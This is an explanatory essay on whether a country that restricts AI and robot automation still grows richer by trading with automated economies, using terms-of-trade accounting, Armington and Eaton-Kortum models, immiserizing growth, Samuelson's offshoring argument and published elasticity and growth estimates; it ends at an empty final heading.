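# Does a country that holds back from automation still grow richer by trading with automated economies?

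## What the question is and how economists measure the answer

Countries will probably not all automate at the same pace. As AI systems and robots become able to do more kinds of work, some governments may let them spread through the whole economy, while others may hold them back, for instance to protect jobs. A country that holds back produces less than it could. But it can still buy from countries that automate, and if automation makes their goods cheaper, its people can afford more even if nothing changes at home. Economists use trade theory to study whether this makes the country richer, and they have recently begun to estimate the effect for AI.

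Suppose a country (the restraining country) bans advanced AI and robots from its farms, factories and offices. Its trading partners (the automated economies) have no such ban, and machines come to do most of the work that people did there. Trade stays open. The question is whether residents of the restraining country can consume more ten years later than they could before. The answer depends first on what the ban covers.

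### Three strengths of restraint

The mildest version of holding back from automation is a production ban, under which domestic firms may not automate but anyone may import anything. An accounting firm that may not run an AI agent (a program that carries out whole tasks on its own) can get around this ban by paying a foreign company to run one, which on paper is buying a service from abroad. To prevent this, a stricter version also bans imported AI services. The strictest version bans goods made in automated factories abroad as well.

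The country keeps the gain from cheap goods under the production ban and the ban on AI services, but loses it under a ban on the goods themselves, because buyers can't get the cheaper car. A ban on the goods would also be hard to keep narrow. Once the country's partners have automated most of their industry, the ban would cover nearly everything they sell, and the country would drift towards autarky, which means no trade with other countries.

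Imported AI services need a separate rule because they can replace work in local trades that never faced foreign competition. Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Burning the Bridge*, models an economy whose firms hand tasks to foreign agents. An accounting firm that does this still has local customers, but part of what they pay now goes abroad, and the country has to earn that money by exporting. Once wages have fallen to the lowest level at which people will take paid work, more use of foreign agents in local services lowers the country's income in the model. Residents may still consume more, because the services get cheaper. With Brazil's accounts as the reference, real output also falls if the foreign supplier keeps more than about 15 percent of the cost saving, however little the agents cost to run. For firms that sell on world markets, the threshold is about 66 percent, since agents can help them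 produce and export more. Levy Yeyati has no data on the supplier's actual share and tries a range of values, so the loss is a possibility rather than a forecast. A country that let in cheap goods but kept out AI services would avoid the loss, but its residents would still pay the higher price of accounting done by people.

Governments can also limit imports without stopping them. Kranz (2026), in *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security*, proposes a scheme in which exporters earn certificates and importers must hand them in. The price of a certificate works like a tariff on imports and a subsidy on exports, and domestic production cannot fall below a level the government picks. In Kranz's two-country example, both countries keep trading every product under this scheme, but they trade at most half of them when each sets its own tariffs and export subsidies. Kranz has strategic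 goods such as computer chips and rare earths in mind, though the paper ends with a discussion of transformative AI. Such a limit would keep part of the gain from cheap goods.

### Real income, real GDP and the terms of trade

Real GDP is the volume of what a country produces, with price changes taken out. Real income is what that production can buy. The two are the same in an economy without trade, but they can differ when people consume imports and pay for them with exports, because the terms of trade can change. The terms of trade are the price of a country's exports divided by the price of its imports. When they rise, the same exports buy more imports.

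Suppose a country of 100 workers grows 100 tonnes of grain a year. It eats 80 tonnes and trades the other 20 for 20 machines. Then its trading partner automates, and the price of a machine falls from one tonne of grain to half a tonne. The same 20 tonnes now buy 40 machines, so the country's terms of trade have doubled. Its real GDP has not changed, because the same 100 workers still grow 100 tonnes, but its people now get 20 more machines a year and eat as much grain as before.

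Statisticians have a name for the difference. The United Nations, in the draft of its 2025 manual of national accounts, calls it the trading gain and gives this formula:

T = (X − M)/P − (X/Pₓ − M/Pₘ)

X and M are exports and imports at current prices, Pₓ and Pₘ are their price indices, and P is a general price index. In the example X and M are both 20, Pₓ is 1 and Pₘ is 0.5, so T is 0 − (20 − 40), or 20. Real GDP of 100 plus the trading gain of 20 gives a real income of 120. (Economists disagree about which index to use for P, but when trade balances the first term is zero and the choice makes no difference.)

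Twenty percent is a little high because it values the extra machines at the old price. At the new prices, the rise is 11 percent. A chained index, which updates the prices as they fall, gives about 15 percent. The gain depends heavily on how much the country trades. Statistics Canada's *Real gross domestic product compared with real gross domestic income* sets out a method that weights a change in the terms of trade by trade's share of GDP, which is one fifth here.

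It is a standard result that a country's income can rise without its output rising. Oulton (2021), in *The effect of changes in the terms of trade on GDP and welfare*, uses two textbook models, one in which the country imports a consumer good and one in which it imports an input for its own production. In both, better terms of trade raise welfare and leave GDP unchanged. As a real example, Oulton mentions countries that could import computers and telecoms equipment at fast-falling prices, which is about the closest recent precedent for cheap AI-made goods.

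Kehoe and Ruhl (2007), in *Are Shocks to the Terms of Trade Shocks to Productivity?*, reach the same result. (They define the terms of trade inversely, as import prices over export prices, so a rise is unfavorable in their paper.) In their model, more expensive imports reduce consumption much as a fall in productivity would, but have no first-order effect on real GDP. Yet in the United States and Mexico, real GDP has tended to fall when imports became more expensive. Something the simple model leaves out may connect import prices to real GDP.

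If buyers switch from home-made goods to imports that have become cheaper, real GDP may fall while real income rises, as Statistics Canada points out for the case of a stronger currency. So GDP growth is a poor guide to whether holding back from automation has benefited a country's residents. For this reason, *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the OECD and Harvard, uses real income per head. This is the usual measure of absolute welfare, meaning what residents can consume, regardless of what other countries have.

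### Three meanings of "richer"

A claim that a country holding back from automation gets richer needs a comparison, and people use at least three. The grain country can illustrate them if we add two assumptions. First, without trade, it would have to build its own machines, and each would take the labour that grows two tonnes of grain. Second, if it automated its farms, it would grow twice as much grain and world prices would stay the same.

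| Situation | Grain (tonnes) | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Today, before anyone automates | 80 | 20 |
| No trade, no automation at home | 80 | 10 |
| Partner automates, the country abstains and trades | 80 | 40 |
| Partner and country both automate | 160 | 80 |

The abstaining country is richer than it is today and richer than it would be without trade, but exactly half as rich as it would be if it automated. Economists would call the income it gives up by abstaining its forgone gain. These comparisons are consistent, but two people can still disagree about whether restraint made the country poorer, because one compares its income with today's and the other with what it would have been under automation.

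"Richer than today" is the easiest of these tests to pass for reasons unrelated to trade. Most economies grow a little in most years, so the comparison is informative only if everything else is held constant, as in the table.

The claim that a country is richer with trade than without it rests on comparative advantage, the idea that a country gains by specialising in the goods for which it gives up the least of other goods. This holds even when its trading partner is better at making everything. Suppose the automated economy can produce 10 tonnes of grain or 25 machines per worker, while the restraining country can produce one tonne or half a machine. The automated economy is ten times as productive in grain and fifty times as productive in machines. But it gives up 0.4 tonnes of grain for each machine it makes, while the restraining country gives up two tonnes. If a machine trades for any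 amount of grain between these, such as half a tonne, both countries gain. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) reproduces this in a computer model of two countries, which together consume more once they can trade.

The theory of comparative advantage compares trade with no trade, so it does not imply that a country gains every time its partner becomes more productive. The partner may get better at producing what the country sells. Filippucci and colleagues explicitly separate these questions. They measure how AI affects incomes in a world that already trades, including in a scenario where one country abstains from AI, and do not compare that world with one without trade.

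The hardest test is whether the country ends up richer than it would have been if it had automated, and most of the worry about falling behind comes from this comparison. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, responds to the objection that poor countries need not care about growth if AI makes imports nearly free. It argues that people still need an income to buy cheap things, and that the loss is the gap between what they have and what they could have had. In its central scenario, AI reaches production in developing countries ten years late. These countries still gain enormously in the end, but after 25 years their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. This figure does not apply directly to a country that holds back from automation. The scenario models a delay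 rather than a refusal, which understates the loss, but the model also excludes trade and therefore any gains from cheap imports.

Unlike the comparisons above, relative power depends on how other countries are doing. It is a country's economic and military capacity compared with theirs. Total size matters as well as income per head, and a country can lose relative power even while every resident becomes better off. In the example, the restraining country's consumption rises and its output stays at 100 tonnes, while its partner's output may have multiplied. Whether a government should worry about this is a separate question, which higher real income does not settle.

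### How fast automated economies might grow

The stakes depend on how fast the automated economies grow, and published figures for that growth differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Income per head in the richest economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900.

Among the lower forecasts, Filippucci and colleagues expect AI to add between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in real income per head over the next decade, depending on the country. They cite other estimates, for productivity growth, that start below 0.1 points. In these studies, AI is mostly a tool that speeds up some of the tasks people do. Filippucci and colleagues assume an average gain of 30 percent on such tasks, and their baseline list of tasks reflects what language models could do in 2023. Such an economy has hardly automated in the sense used here, which is that machines do much or all of the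 work.

The survey in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is more telling, because it covered a world much closer to that. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists and 52 AI experts. The median forecast for US GDP growth was 2.5 percent a year, compared with official and private baselines that the report puts at 2.0 percent for the medium run and 1.7 percent for the long run. The survey also included a rapid scenario for 2030, in which AI can run a company as well as a competent chief executive and robots can do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance. Their median forecast if it happened was only 3.5 percent growth a year by 2050, with an 80 percent range from 1 to 7 percent. Their reasons included the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, the slow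 spread of earlier technologies, and the lack of any precedent for double-digit growth in a developed economy.

Growth estimates that assume full automation are very different. In a review of growth models, the economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would raise the growth rate dramatically. Coefficient Giving uses 18 percent a year for a fully automated economy, based on a 2024 model by Korinek and Suh, and assumes that robots can do most physical work too. Growth is usually called "explosive" at 30 percent a year, roughly ten times the present growth of world output, following Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a model from the same year in which world growth could pass 30 percent in 2045.

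The argument for such rates is a feedback loop in which more output pays for more machines and AI researchers, which raise output again. The argument against is that new ideas get harder to find and that a few tasks that nobody can automate may hold back the rest. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) work out the condition under which the feedback loop outweighs these obstacles. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors is enough to cause a singularity (growth that accelerates without limit) within six years. They call the simulation simple, and it shows what is possible under their equations more than what is likely.

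If automation adds half a percentage point to annual growth, an economy is about 10 percent larger after twenty years than it would have been. If automation raises growth to 18 percent a year, the economy reaches 27 times its starting size in that time, and at 30 percent it reaches 190 times. In the half-point case, a country that doesn't automate forgoes about a tenth of its income, and cheaper imports might make up a fair part of that. In the 18 percent case, cheap imports could make its residents several times richer than they are today, but still far poorer than if the country had automated.

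## How a partner's automation raises income through cheaper imports

The grain-growing country became richer because the price of a machine fell by half. That figure was an assumption. The actual fall depends on how much more the partner produces and how willing buyers are to switch to its goods.

When a country automates its machine factories, the same number of workers can build more machines, and each machine costs less to make. Competing factories cut their prices to sell the extra machines. The country that holds back from automation supplies as much grain as before, but grain is now scarcer relative to machines, so each tonne buys more of them. Its farmers gain without changing anything, provided the partner's firms compete, because a monopolist could keep its price up and pocket the saving.

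Economists expect AI to work this way too. Yildirim (2026) describes it as a productivity shock that reaches other countries through trade. It lowers their import prices, but countries that adopt little AI may become less competitive in the industries most exposed to it. A very small model can show both effects.

### A model with two countries

Suppose each of two countries makes one good of its own, people everywhere buy some of both, and trade costs nothing. Economists call this an Armington model, after the economist who in 1969 first treated goods as different simply because they come from different countries. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly buyers respond to relative prices. If σ is 5, a good that becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to the other sells about 5 percent more relative to it.

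Call the restraining country home, and let G be the partner's output divided by home's. Prices adjust until buyers take everything that both countries produce, which requires

home price / partner price = G^(1/σ)

This ratio is home's terms of trade. Now let home produce one unit and set its price at 1, so that home's income is 1 and the partner's good costs G^(−1/σ). When σ is constant, dividing home's income by its cost of living gives

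home real income = (1 + G^((σ−1)/σ))^(1/(σ−1))

home share of world income = 1 / (1 + G^((σ−1)/σ))

The worked figures in this section come from putting numbers into these formulas and simple extensions of them, not from a published study. The two countries start at equal size, so G is 1 and home has half of world income.

Suppose σ is 5 and the partner automates until it produces ten times as much as before. Its goods become 37 percent cheaper relative to home's, and home's real income rises by about 38 percent. If the partner produces a hundred times as much, home's real income rises by about 113 percent, even though the same workers at home are still making the same goods in the same way.

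Home's share of world income falls from 50 percent to about 14 percent when the partner grows tenfold, and to about 2.5 percent when it grows a hundredfold. The partner keeps most of the benefit of its own growth, and its real income rises by a factor of 8.7 in the tenfold case. If Home had automated to the same extent, its income would have risen tenfold instead of by 38 percent.

Home keeps gaining as long as the partner grows. As the partner's goods get cheaper, home's residents buy more of them, until almost all their spending goes on imports. Their real income then rises as fast as home's terms of trade improve, which is roughly the partner's growth rate divided by σ. If the partner grows by 18 percent a year, the rate Coefficient Giving uses for a fully automated economy, home's real income eventually grows by a little over 3 percent a year, faster than the historical average for the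 richest economies.

### Why most of the gain from cheaper imports disappears

A tenfold expansion in the partner country raises Home's income by only 38 percent. The reason is easiest to see in a small change. Suppose output per worker in the partner country rises by 1 percent and, for now, wages stay the same in both countries. The partner's goods become 1 percent cheaper. Home spends half its income on them, so its cost of living falls by 0.5 percent.

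But buyers in both countries now switch to the partner's goods, and home's producers can't sell everything they make until home's wages and prices fall. With σ at 5, they have to fall by 0.8 percent relative to the partner's wages. Half of this fall does no harm, because home's residents spend half their income on home goods, which are now cheaper too. The other half, the competitiveness loss, reduces their real income by 0.4 percent. This cancels four fifths of the gain from cheaper imports and leaves home 0.1 percent richer.

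With m for the share of home's spending that goes on imports and g for the partner's growth, the calculation is:

- gain from cheaper imports: m × g
- competitiveness loss: m × g × (1 − 1/σ)
- what home keeps: m × g / σ

These formulas are exact only for small changes. A tenfold expansion raises home's income by 38 percent, because m rises from one half to 86 percent. If m stayed at one half, the increase would be 26 percent.

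Kleinman, Liu and Redding (2020), in *International Friends and Enemies*, derive the equivalent for many countries and industries. They divide the effect of a partner's growth into three parts. The cost-of-living effect is the saving on imports. The cross-substitution effect is the income a country loses when customers in every market turn to the partner's goods. The market-size effect comes from changes in how much those customers have to spend. Using trade data for 1970 to 2012, they find that the cost-of-living effect is large compared with the effect on money incomes. So a country's wages may fall relative to its partner's while its residents become better off.

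The home country always gains from its partner's growth in the two-country model, but it can lose if there are more countries or if the partner learns to make the same goods it does.

### When growth makes the growing country poorer

The results are very different if σ is below 1. Buyers then want the two goods in fairly fixed proportions, a little like cars and tyres, so they buy only slightly more of a good even when its price falls a lot.

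When σ = 0.5, the partner must accept a relative price a hundred times lower to sell ten times as much. Home's real income rises 3.3-fold, and its share of world income rises from 50 to 91 percent. If the partner's output grows a hundredfold, home's real income rises 3.9-fold. It can never more than quadruple, however much the partner produces, because once the partner's good is almost free, only home's good is still scarce.

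The partner's own real income falls by two thirds in the tenfold case and by 96 percent in the hundredfold case. Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, worked out when this can happen. A country's expansion lowers its export prices, and it loses more income from the lower prices than it gains from the extra output. In the two-country model, further growth hurts the partner whenever σ is smaller than home's share of world income. At σ = 0.5 and equal sizes, the partner is exactly at that threshold, so any growth from there makes it poorer.

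Bhagwati's analysis is more general because the growing country can also produce the kind of goods it imports. Growth is more likely to leave the country poorer if it makes few of these goods itself and if its consumers and producers respond little when import prices rise. For this to happen, though, either foreign demand for its exports must also be inelastic, so that selling more of them earns less, or growth must reduce its own output of the goods it imports.

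A restraining country should probably not count on gaining this way. Firms in the automated economy might keep expanding, since no single firm can hold up the price by producing less, but their government could tax or limit exports. Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, point out that a country which alone makes certain goods has market power and may want to tax exports, although they leave this out of their model. They also assume an elasticity above 1, which rules out immiserizing growth.

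### Related results in two well-known trade models

The assumption that each country makes its own good is crude, but other models lead to similar formulas. In the model of Eaton and Kortum (2002), any country can make any good, and buyers choose the cheapest supplier. Countries are better at some goods than at others. A high value of the parameter θ means that their productivity varies little from good to good, so a small change in costs moves a lot of trade.

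If trade is free and firms need only labour, income in Eaton and Kortum's model follows the same formula as in the two-country model, with σ equal to 1 + θ. Better technology in one country raises income in every country, and that country gains more than the others because its wages rise relative to wages abroad. The formula also implies that home would gain as much if the partner had ten times as many workers as it would if the partner's workers were ten times as productive. Home's gain is therefore the same whether AI and robots count as better technology or as additional labour.

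Eaton and Kortum then fitted the model to manufacturing trade among 19 rich countries in 1990, with realistic trade costs. They raised the technology level of the United States by 20 percent, which makes American manufacturers about 2 percent more productive at their main estimate of θ. If workers can move out of manufacturing, Canada gains 87 percent as much as the United States as a share of income, most European countries gain between 9 and 15 percent as much, and Japan gains 7 percent as much. If workers cannot leave manufacturing, their wages fall. Canada's figure drops to 20 percent, and Germany, which had a very large manufacturing sector, loses about 12 percent as much as the United States gains. Eaton and Kortum conclude that a country benefits greatly from foreign technology only if it is close to the source and can shift its workers into other activities.

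Acemoglu and Ventura assume that each country makes its own goods, but they also let countries invest. When a country builds up capital faster than the others, it produces more of its goods, and the prices of those goods fall. This makes further investment less profitable there and more profitable everywhere else, until all countries grow at the same rate. For the slower country, this is much better than growing at one fifth of its partner's rate.

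The two results differ because the exports require different inputs. In Acemoglu and Ventura's basic model, exports need only capital, so any country can expand them indefinitely by investing. A country that holds back from automation also needs workers to make its exports, and its supply of workers is limited. If capital earns a third of income, as it roughly does in rich countries, and σ is 5, adding investment to the two-country model raises home's eventual growth from 20 to about 27 percent of the partner's rate. Home's rate would catch up with the partner's only as capital's share approached 100 percent, which would mean that home had automated.

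Acemoglu and Ventura also looked for the fall in export prices in data on 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. A plain comparison shows no relationship between growth and the terms of trade. They argue this is misleading because a country that develops better products both grows faster and gets higher prices. So they isolated the growth of countries that were catching up because they had started poor for their level of schooling and health. Among these countries, growing 1 percentage point faster went with a 0.6-point fall in the terms of trade, which implies an elasticity of about 2.6. They call the evidence preliminary. Without the sample's five oil exporters, the estimate barely changes but is significant only at the 10 percent level.

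### Trade costs, local services and new goods

Selling goods abroad is expensive. Eaton and Kortum estimate that freight, unfamiliar rules and languages, and other costs amount to a barrier of 45 percent between the closest countries and 121 percent between the most distant ones. Tariffs are usually a small part of these costs. Even after the steep American increases of 2025, the average tariff actually applied to US imports was 9.6 percent that December, according to *Tariffs in 2025* (Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal, 2026).

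Suppose trade costs in the two-country model are high enough that home initially spends 20 percent of its income on imports instead of 50. With σ at 5, this takes a barrier of about 41 percent. A tenfold expansion of the partner then raises home's income by 11 percent instead of 38, and a hundredfold expansion raises it by 41 percent instead of 113. The import share rises to 47 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second, because the partner's goods become cheap enough to be worth buying despite the trade costs. High trade costs considerably delay the gain, but if the partner keeps growing, home still ends up growing at the partner's rate divided by σ.

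Services that people can't import are a more lasting obstacle. A haircut or a place in a nursery takes the same number of local working hours however cheap foreign goods become. If home's residents always spend 70 percent of their income on such services and 30 percent on goods that trade freely, the tenfold expansion raises their real income by 10 percent and the hundredfold expansion by 25 percent. Home's eventual growth rate also falls to three tenths of what it would otherwise be. These estimates may be too high, since people tend to spend a rising share of their income on services as goods get cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between goods and services is 0.5, real income can at most roughly double, even if all goods become free.

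The share of such services is partly the government's choice, since it depends on whether the country lets in foreign AI services.

Besides making more of the same goods, the partner could use automated research to develop new ones, such as medicines for diseases that doctors cannot yet treat. Trade spreads the benefit of these goods too, but the terms of trade do not measure it.

Suppose the partner makes ten times as many kinds of goods, while its output of each existing good stays the same. Every good sells for the same price as before, so home's terms of trade do not change. With σ at 5, home's real income still rises by 53 percent, compared with 38 percent when the partner makes more of its old goods. Home's residents gain from the wider choice, and the partner doesn't have to cut its prices to sell the new products because each has its own buyers. Acemoglu and Ventura make the same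 point about the exporting country, whose export prices need not fall if its range of products grows in step with its income.

Official statistics would miss most of this gain. A price index compares the prices of goods that exist in both periods, so it leaves out a new medicine, which had no price last year. The formula for the trading gain would therefore give zero in this example. The 53 percent gain may be too low for medicines, because an elasticity of 5 implies that buyers have fairly close alternatives, and a patient with an untreatable disease has none. With an elasticity of 2, the same tenfold increase in variety raises home's real income 5.5-fold. However, a company with a patent on a drug can charge far more than it costs to make, and much of the benefit goes to the company's owners until the patent runs out.

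### Which elasticity applies

All of these results depend heavily on σ, and economists disagree about its value. Many studies instead report a "trade elasticity", which measures how much trade falls when trade costs rise. In simple models, σ is the trade elasticity plus one.

*Estimating the Armington Elasticity* (Bajzik, Havranek and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest survey, with 3,524 estimates from 42 papers. The average is about 1.5, but researchers tend not to report estimates that are negative or close to zero, which pushes the average up, and weaker studies tend to find lower values, which pulls it down. After correcting for both problems, Bajzik and colleagues arrive at a range of 2.5 to 5.1, with a median of 3.8.

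Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2023), in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*, find a lower value. They studied changes in the standard tariff a country must charge every World Trade Organization member with which it has no special agreement. Governments rarely set this tariff with small exporters in mind, so small exporters' sales are a fairly clean test of its effect. The elasticity of trade is 0.76 after a year and about 2 after seven to ten years, but these figures leave out tariff payments. Calculating gains from trade requires including those payments, which lowers the long-run elasticity to about 1 and makes σ about 2. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (2025) has an even lower estimate of σ, 1.45.

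At the other extreme, *Recovering Credible Trade Elasticities from Incredible Trade Reforms* estimates the trade elasticity at about 3 in the short run and 14 in the long run, based on US imports from China and Vietnam between 1974 and 2017. It argues that most tariff studies get the long run wrong because of what firms expect. A firm that thinks a tariff cut may not last won't build a factory to take advantage of it, so trade grows less than it would if everyone believed the cut was permanent. According to the paper, this problem is especially serious for changes in standard tariffs, which Boehm and colleagues use.

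The table shows what these values imply in the two-country model, with free trade and no local services.

| σ | Where the value comes from | Home income, partner output ×10 | Home share of world income | Home income, partner output ×100 | Home share of world income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | close to the raw average for mining in Bajzik and colleagues | +231% | 91% | +292% | 99% |
| 2 | Boehm and colleagues | +108% | 24% | +450% | 9% |
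| 3.8 | median of Bajzik and colleagues | +52% | 15% | +165% | 3% |
| 5 | near the top of the range in Bajzik and colleagues | +38% | 14% | +113% | 2.5% |
| 15 | *Recovering Credible Trade Elasticities from Incredible Trade Reforms* | +12% | 10% | +29% | 1.3% |

Long-run estimates suit automation better than short-run ones, because machines that make goods cheaply will go on doing so and firms would expect the lower prices to last. That is a reason to take the high estimate seriously. But it comes from the two countries whose sales to the United States grew the most, and it measures how easily American buyers switch to one particular supplier. The question here is how easily people switch between domestic and foreign goods in general. Bajzik and colleagues note that the elasticity between home and foreign goods is often only about half the elasticity between goods from different foreign countries.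 A value between 2 and 5 therefore seems more reasonable than 15, though the evidence doesn't settle it.

Estimates of the trade elasticity also depend on the model, as Simonovska and Waugh found in *Trade Models, Trade Elasticities, and the Gains from Trade* when they fitted five trade models to the same data on price differences between countries. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Richer economic models imply much larger welfare gains from international trade*, the elasticity for 2017 is 3.37 in the most detailed of the models with a fixed range of goods, about 25 percent lower than in Eaton and Kortum's model and about 50 percent lower than in the Armington model. Someone who uses one model's elasticity in another can therefore misjudge the gain considerably.

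A country's σ also depends on what it sells. Before any correction, the estimates that Bajzik and colleagues collected average 0.83 for farming, mining and other primary goods, and 0.58 for mining alone. If these are roughly right, a restraining country's share of world income could rise if it exports copper or lithium to an automated economy that can't find another source or a substitute. The results for higher values of σ are more likely to apply to an exporter of ordinary manufactures.

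All these estimates come from fairly small changes in tariffs and prices, and nobody knows whether σ would stay the same if one economy became many times larger than its partners. Suppose the partner grows by 18 percent a year for twenty years, while a country that started out the same size doesn't automate. With free trade and no local services, that country's real income would triple if σ is 2, rise by 65 percent if σ is 5, and rise by 19 percent if σ is 15.

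## When a partner's automation makes a country poorer

All these gains depend on the two-country model's assumption that only the home country can make its good, which is true of few countries. If a restraining country exports car parts or bookkeeping, its partner's machines may soon be able to do the same work, and the partner's growth can then leave the restraining country poorer.

The economist John Hicks explained in a lecture at Oxford in 1953, when Europe was short of dollars and some economists blamed American progress, that the effect of a country's progress on its trading partners depends on which goods it gets better at making. Progress in the goods it exports makes them cheaper, so its customers gain, while progress in the goods it imports means it needs fewer of them from abroad, so its suppliers have to sell for less. Yang (2009) proved Hicks's claims in *Three Essays on the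 Effects and the Strategy of Technology Improvements* for a simple model in which labour is the only input. In that model, equal progress in every industry never hurts the other country, and neither does progress in the growing country's export industry. Progress in the goods the growing country imports can hurt the other country, unless it goes so far that the two countries swap exports.

### A worked example with two goods

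Suppose the home country and its partner have 100 workers each, and people in both countries spend half their income on good A and half on good B. A worker at home can make 2 units of A or 1 of B, while a worker in the partner country can make 1 of A or 2 of B. Trade costs nothing. Each country's welfare index is the square root of the product of the amounts of A and B it consumes, so the index doubles if consumption of both goods doubles.

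Without trade, home puts half its workers in each industry and gets 100 A and 50 B, for an index of 71. With trade, home makes 200 A, the partner makes 200 B, and they swap half of each. Each country then consumes 100 A and 100 B, which raises home's index to 100.

If the partner's workers become able to make 4 B each, there are 400 B to trade for the same 200 A. B costs half as much as before, and home's index rises to 141.

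Now suppose the partner automates the production of A instead. Until its workers can make 2 A each, nothing changes, because the partner still does best by making only B. At 3 A each, some of its workers switch to making A, B becomes scarcer, and home has to give 1.5 A for each B, so home's index falls to 82. At 4 A each, the partner gives up two units of A for each B it makes, as home does, so neither country gains from trading. Home's index returns to 71, its level without trade.

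If the partner gets even better at making A, home's index returns to 100. At 8 A per worker, the partner gives up four units of A for each unit of B it makes, while home gives up only two. Home therefore moves all its workers into B and imports A, which is now very cheap.

| Partner's output per worker | Home exports | Home's index | Partner's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A or 2 B, without trade | nothing | 71 | 71 |
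| 1 A or 2 B | A | 100 | 100 |
| 1 A or 4 B | A | 141 | 141 |
| 3 A or 2 B | A | 82 | 122 |
| 4 A or 2 B | nothing | 71 | 141 |
| 8 A or 2 B | B | 100 | 200 |
| 20 A or 2 B | B | 158 | 316 |
| 10 A or 20 B | A | 141 | 707 |

In the last row the partner is ten times as productive in both goods as it was at the start. Home gains, but it would gain the same amount if the partner were twice or a hundred times as productive. Once the partner is big enough to make both goods for itself, home trades at the partner's domestic prices, and equal growth in both industries doesn't change those prices. From then on, home's gain depends on how much the partner's relative costs differ from its own. This is worse for home than the earlier result, in which it kept gaining for as long as the partner grew. Real exports probably fall somewhere between the two cases, since most have close substitutes but few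 have perfect ones.

The recovery also depends on home's workers changing industries. If they all had to stay in A, home's index would be 50 instead of 100 when the partner makes 8 A per worker, and 32 instead of 158 when it makes 20. Similarly, in Eaton and Kortum's model, Germany lost from American progress only when workers could not leave manufacturing.

### Samuelson's argument and the case of swapped exports

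The example simplifies one from Samuelson's *Where Ricardo and Mill Rebut and Confirm Arguments of Mainstream Economists* (2004). American companies were then moving call centres and programming jobs to India, and many prominent economists argued that America as a whole was bound to gain. Samuelson, who won the Nobel prize for economics in 1970, called this "dead wrong".

In Samuelson's example, China has ten times as many workers as the United States and a tenth of the productivity. If China becomes four times as productive in the good it exports, real income doubles in both countries. If it instead becomes sixteen times as productive in the good the United States exports, trade stops and American real income halves. American wages buy less for as long as the new technology is in use, even though everyone in the model finds a new job.

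Trade rarely stops altogether, so Samuelson added a third good that both countries make at first. China's productivity in this good doubles, American producers stop making it, and the United States imports all it needs. The two countries now trade more than before, but American real income falls by 20.6 percent. In this example, the United States is still 26 percent better off than it would be without trade. Samuelson didn't recommend tariffs, and warned that a democracy trying to defend itself this way may often harm itself.

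Samuelson's two-good example stops at the point where trade vanishes. Ruffin and Jones, in *International Technology Transfer*, consider a case where the two countries swap exports. Their home country has 100 workers, each able to make one unit of either good. The foreign country has 480 workers and needs six to make a unit of the first good and four to make a unit of the second. Home exports the first good until foreign firms acquire its technique. Home then loses its main industry, and all its workers move to making the second good. Its consumption of the first good rises from 50 units to 200, while its consumption of the second falls from 60 to 50. If foreign firms had copied both techniques, home would no longer have gained from trade. Jones and Ruffin (2008), in *The technology transfer paradox*, show that with any finite number of goods and equal spending on each, a country can gain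 when the other acquires its best technique, provided their relative sizes fall within a certain range.

In the two-good version, home gains only if it was originally better at making both goods, which a restraining country is unlikely to be. But Ruffin and Jones assume that the foreign country only catches up with home. An automated economy could far surpass home, and then home can gain even if it was never better at making the other good, as in the row of the table with 20 A.

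So a country that holds back may be most at risk in the middle stage, when its partner has become good at making the first country's exports but not yet overwhelmingly good. Ralph Gomory and William Baumol reached a related conclusion in a book discussed in the Wilson Center's *New Thinking in International Trade*. They describe zones in which both countries gain from one country's progress and zones of conflict in which one gains at the other's expense, and they advise a rich country to compete hardest against countries at a similar stage of development. At the conference that led to the volume, the economist Phillip Swagel accepted the theory but argued that China's rise had in practice helped Americans by lowering prices.

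### How far income can fall

Home's index never drops below 71 in the table, its level without trade. Whatever the partner invents, home's workers can still make everything they could make before, so a country that is free not to trade should do no worse than it would without trade. A partner's automation can therefore take away at most what the country gains from trade today.

In standard trade models this gain is fairly small. *The Global Welfare Impact of China* (di Giovanni, Levchenko and Zhang, 2014) reports that in models of the kind it uses, the median gain from all trade among 75 countries is 4.5 percent, ranging from 0.5 to 12.2 percent. The paper's own model assumes that buyers switch very easily between suppliers, which keeps the figures low. In the two-country model of the previous section, a country that spends a fifth of its income on imports would lose about 5 percent of its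 real income by giving up trade if σ is 5, and 20 percent if σ is 2.

But a country can end up below the autarky level in several ways, one of which is debt. Suppose home owes its partner 40 B a year. At the original prices, the payment takes a fifth of home's income and leaves its residents with an index of 80. When the partner's workers can make 4 A each, B costs home twice as much and the payment takes two fifths of its income. The index drops to 42, compared with the 71 that home could reach if it owed nothing. Countries that borrow in dollars and sell goods that are getting cheaper are in this position.

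Losing skills makes a country worse off under autarky. After a generation of making only A, home's workers might each make half a unit of B instead of a whole one, and their index under autarky would then be 50. In Levy Yeyati's model of imported AI agents, as a country stops doing a kind of work, returning it to its own workers becomes more expensive, and the foreign supplier can charge more when the contract is renewed.

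For a small, specialised economy, the floor may be too low to be reassuring. A country that relies on oil or tourism and imports its food can't feed itself if it stops trading. The models with a median gain of 4.5 percent don't capture this danger, because they concentrate on manufacturing and allow every country to make every kind of good at some cost.

The floor also applies only to the country's total income. The incomes of people who worked in the old export industry can fall much further, and so can the country's total income if those people don't find other work.

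### Why other suppliers matter

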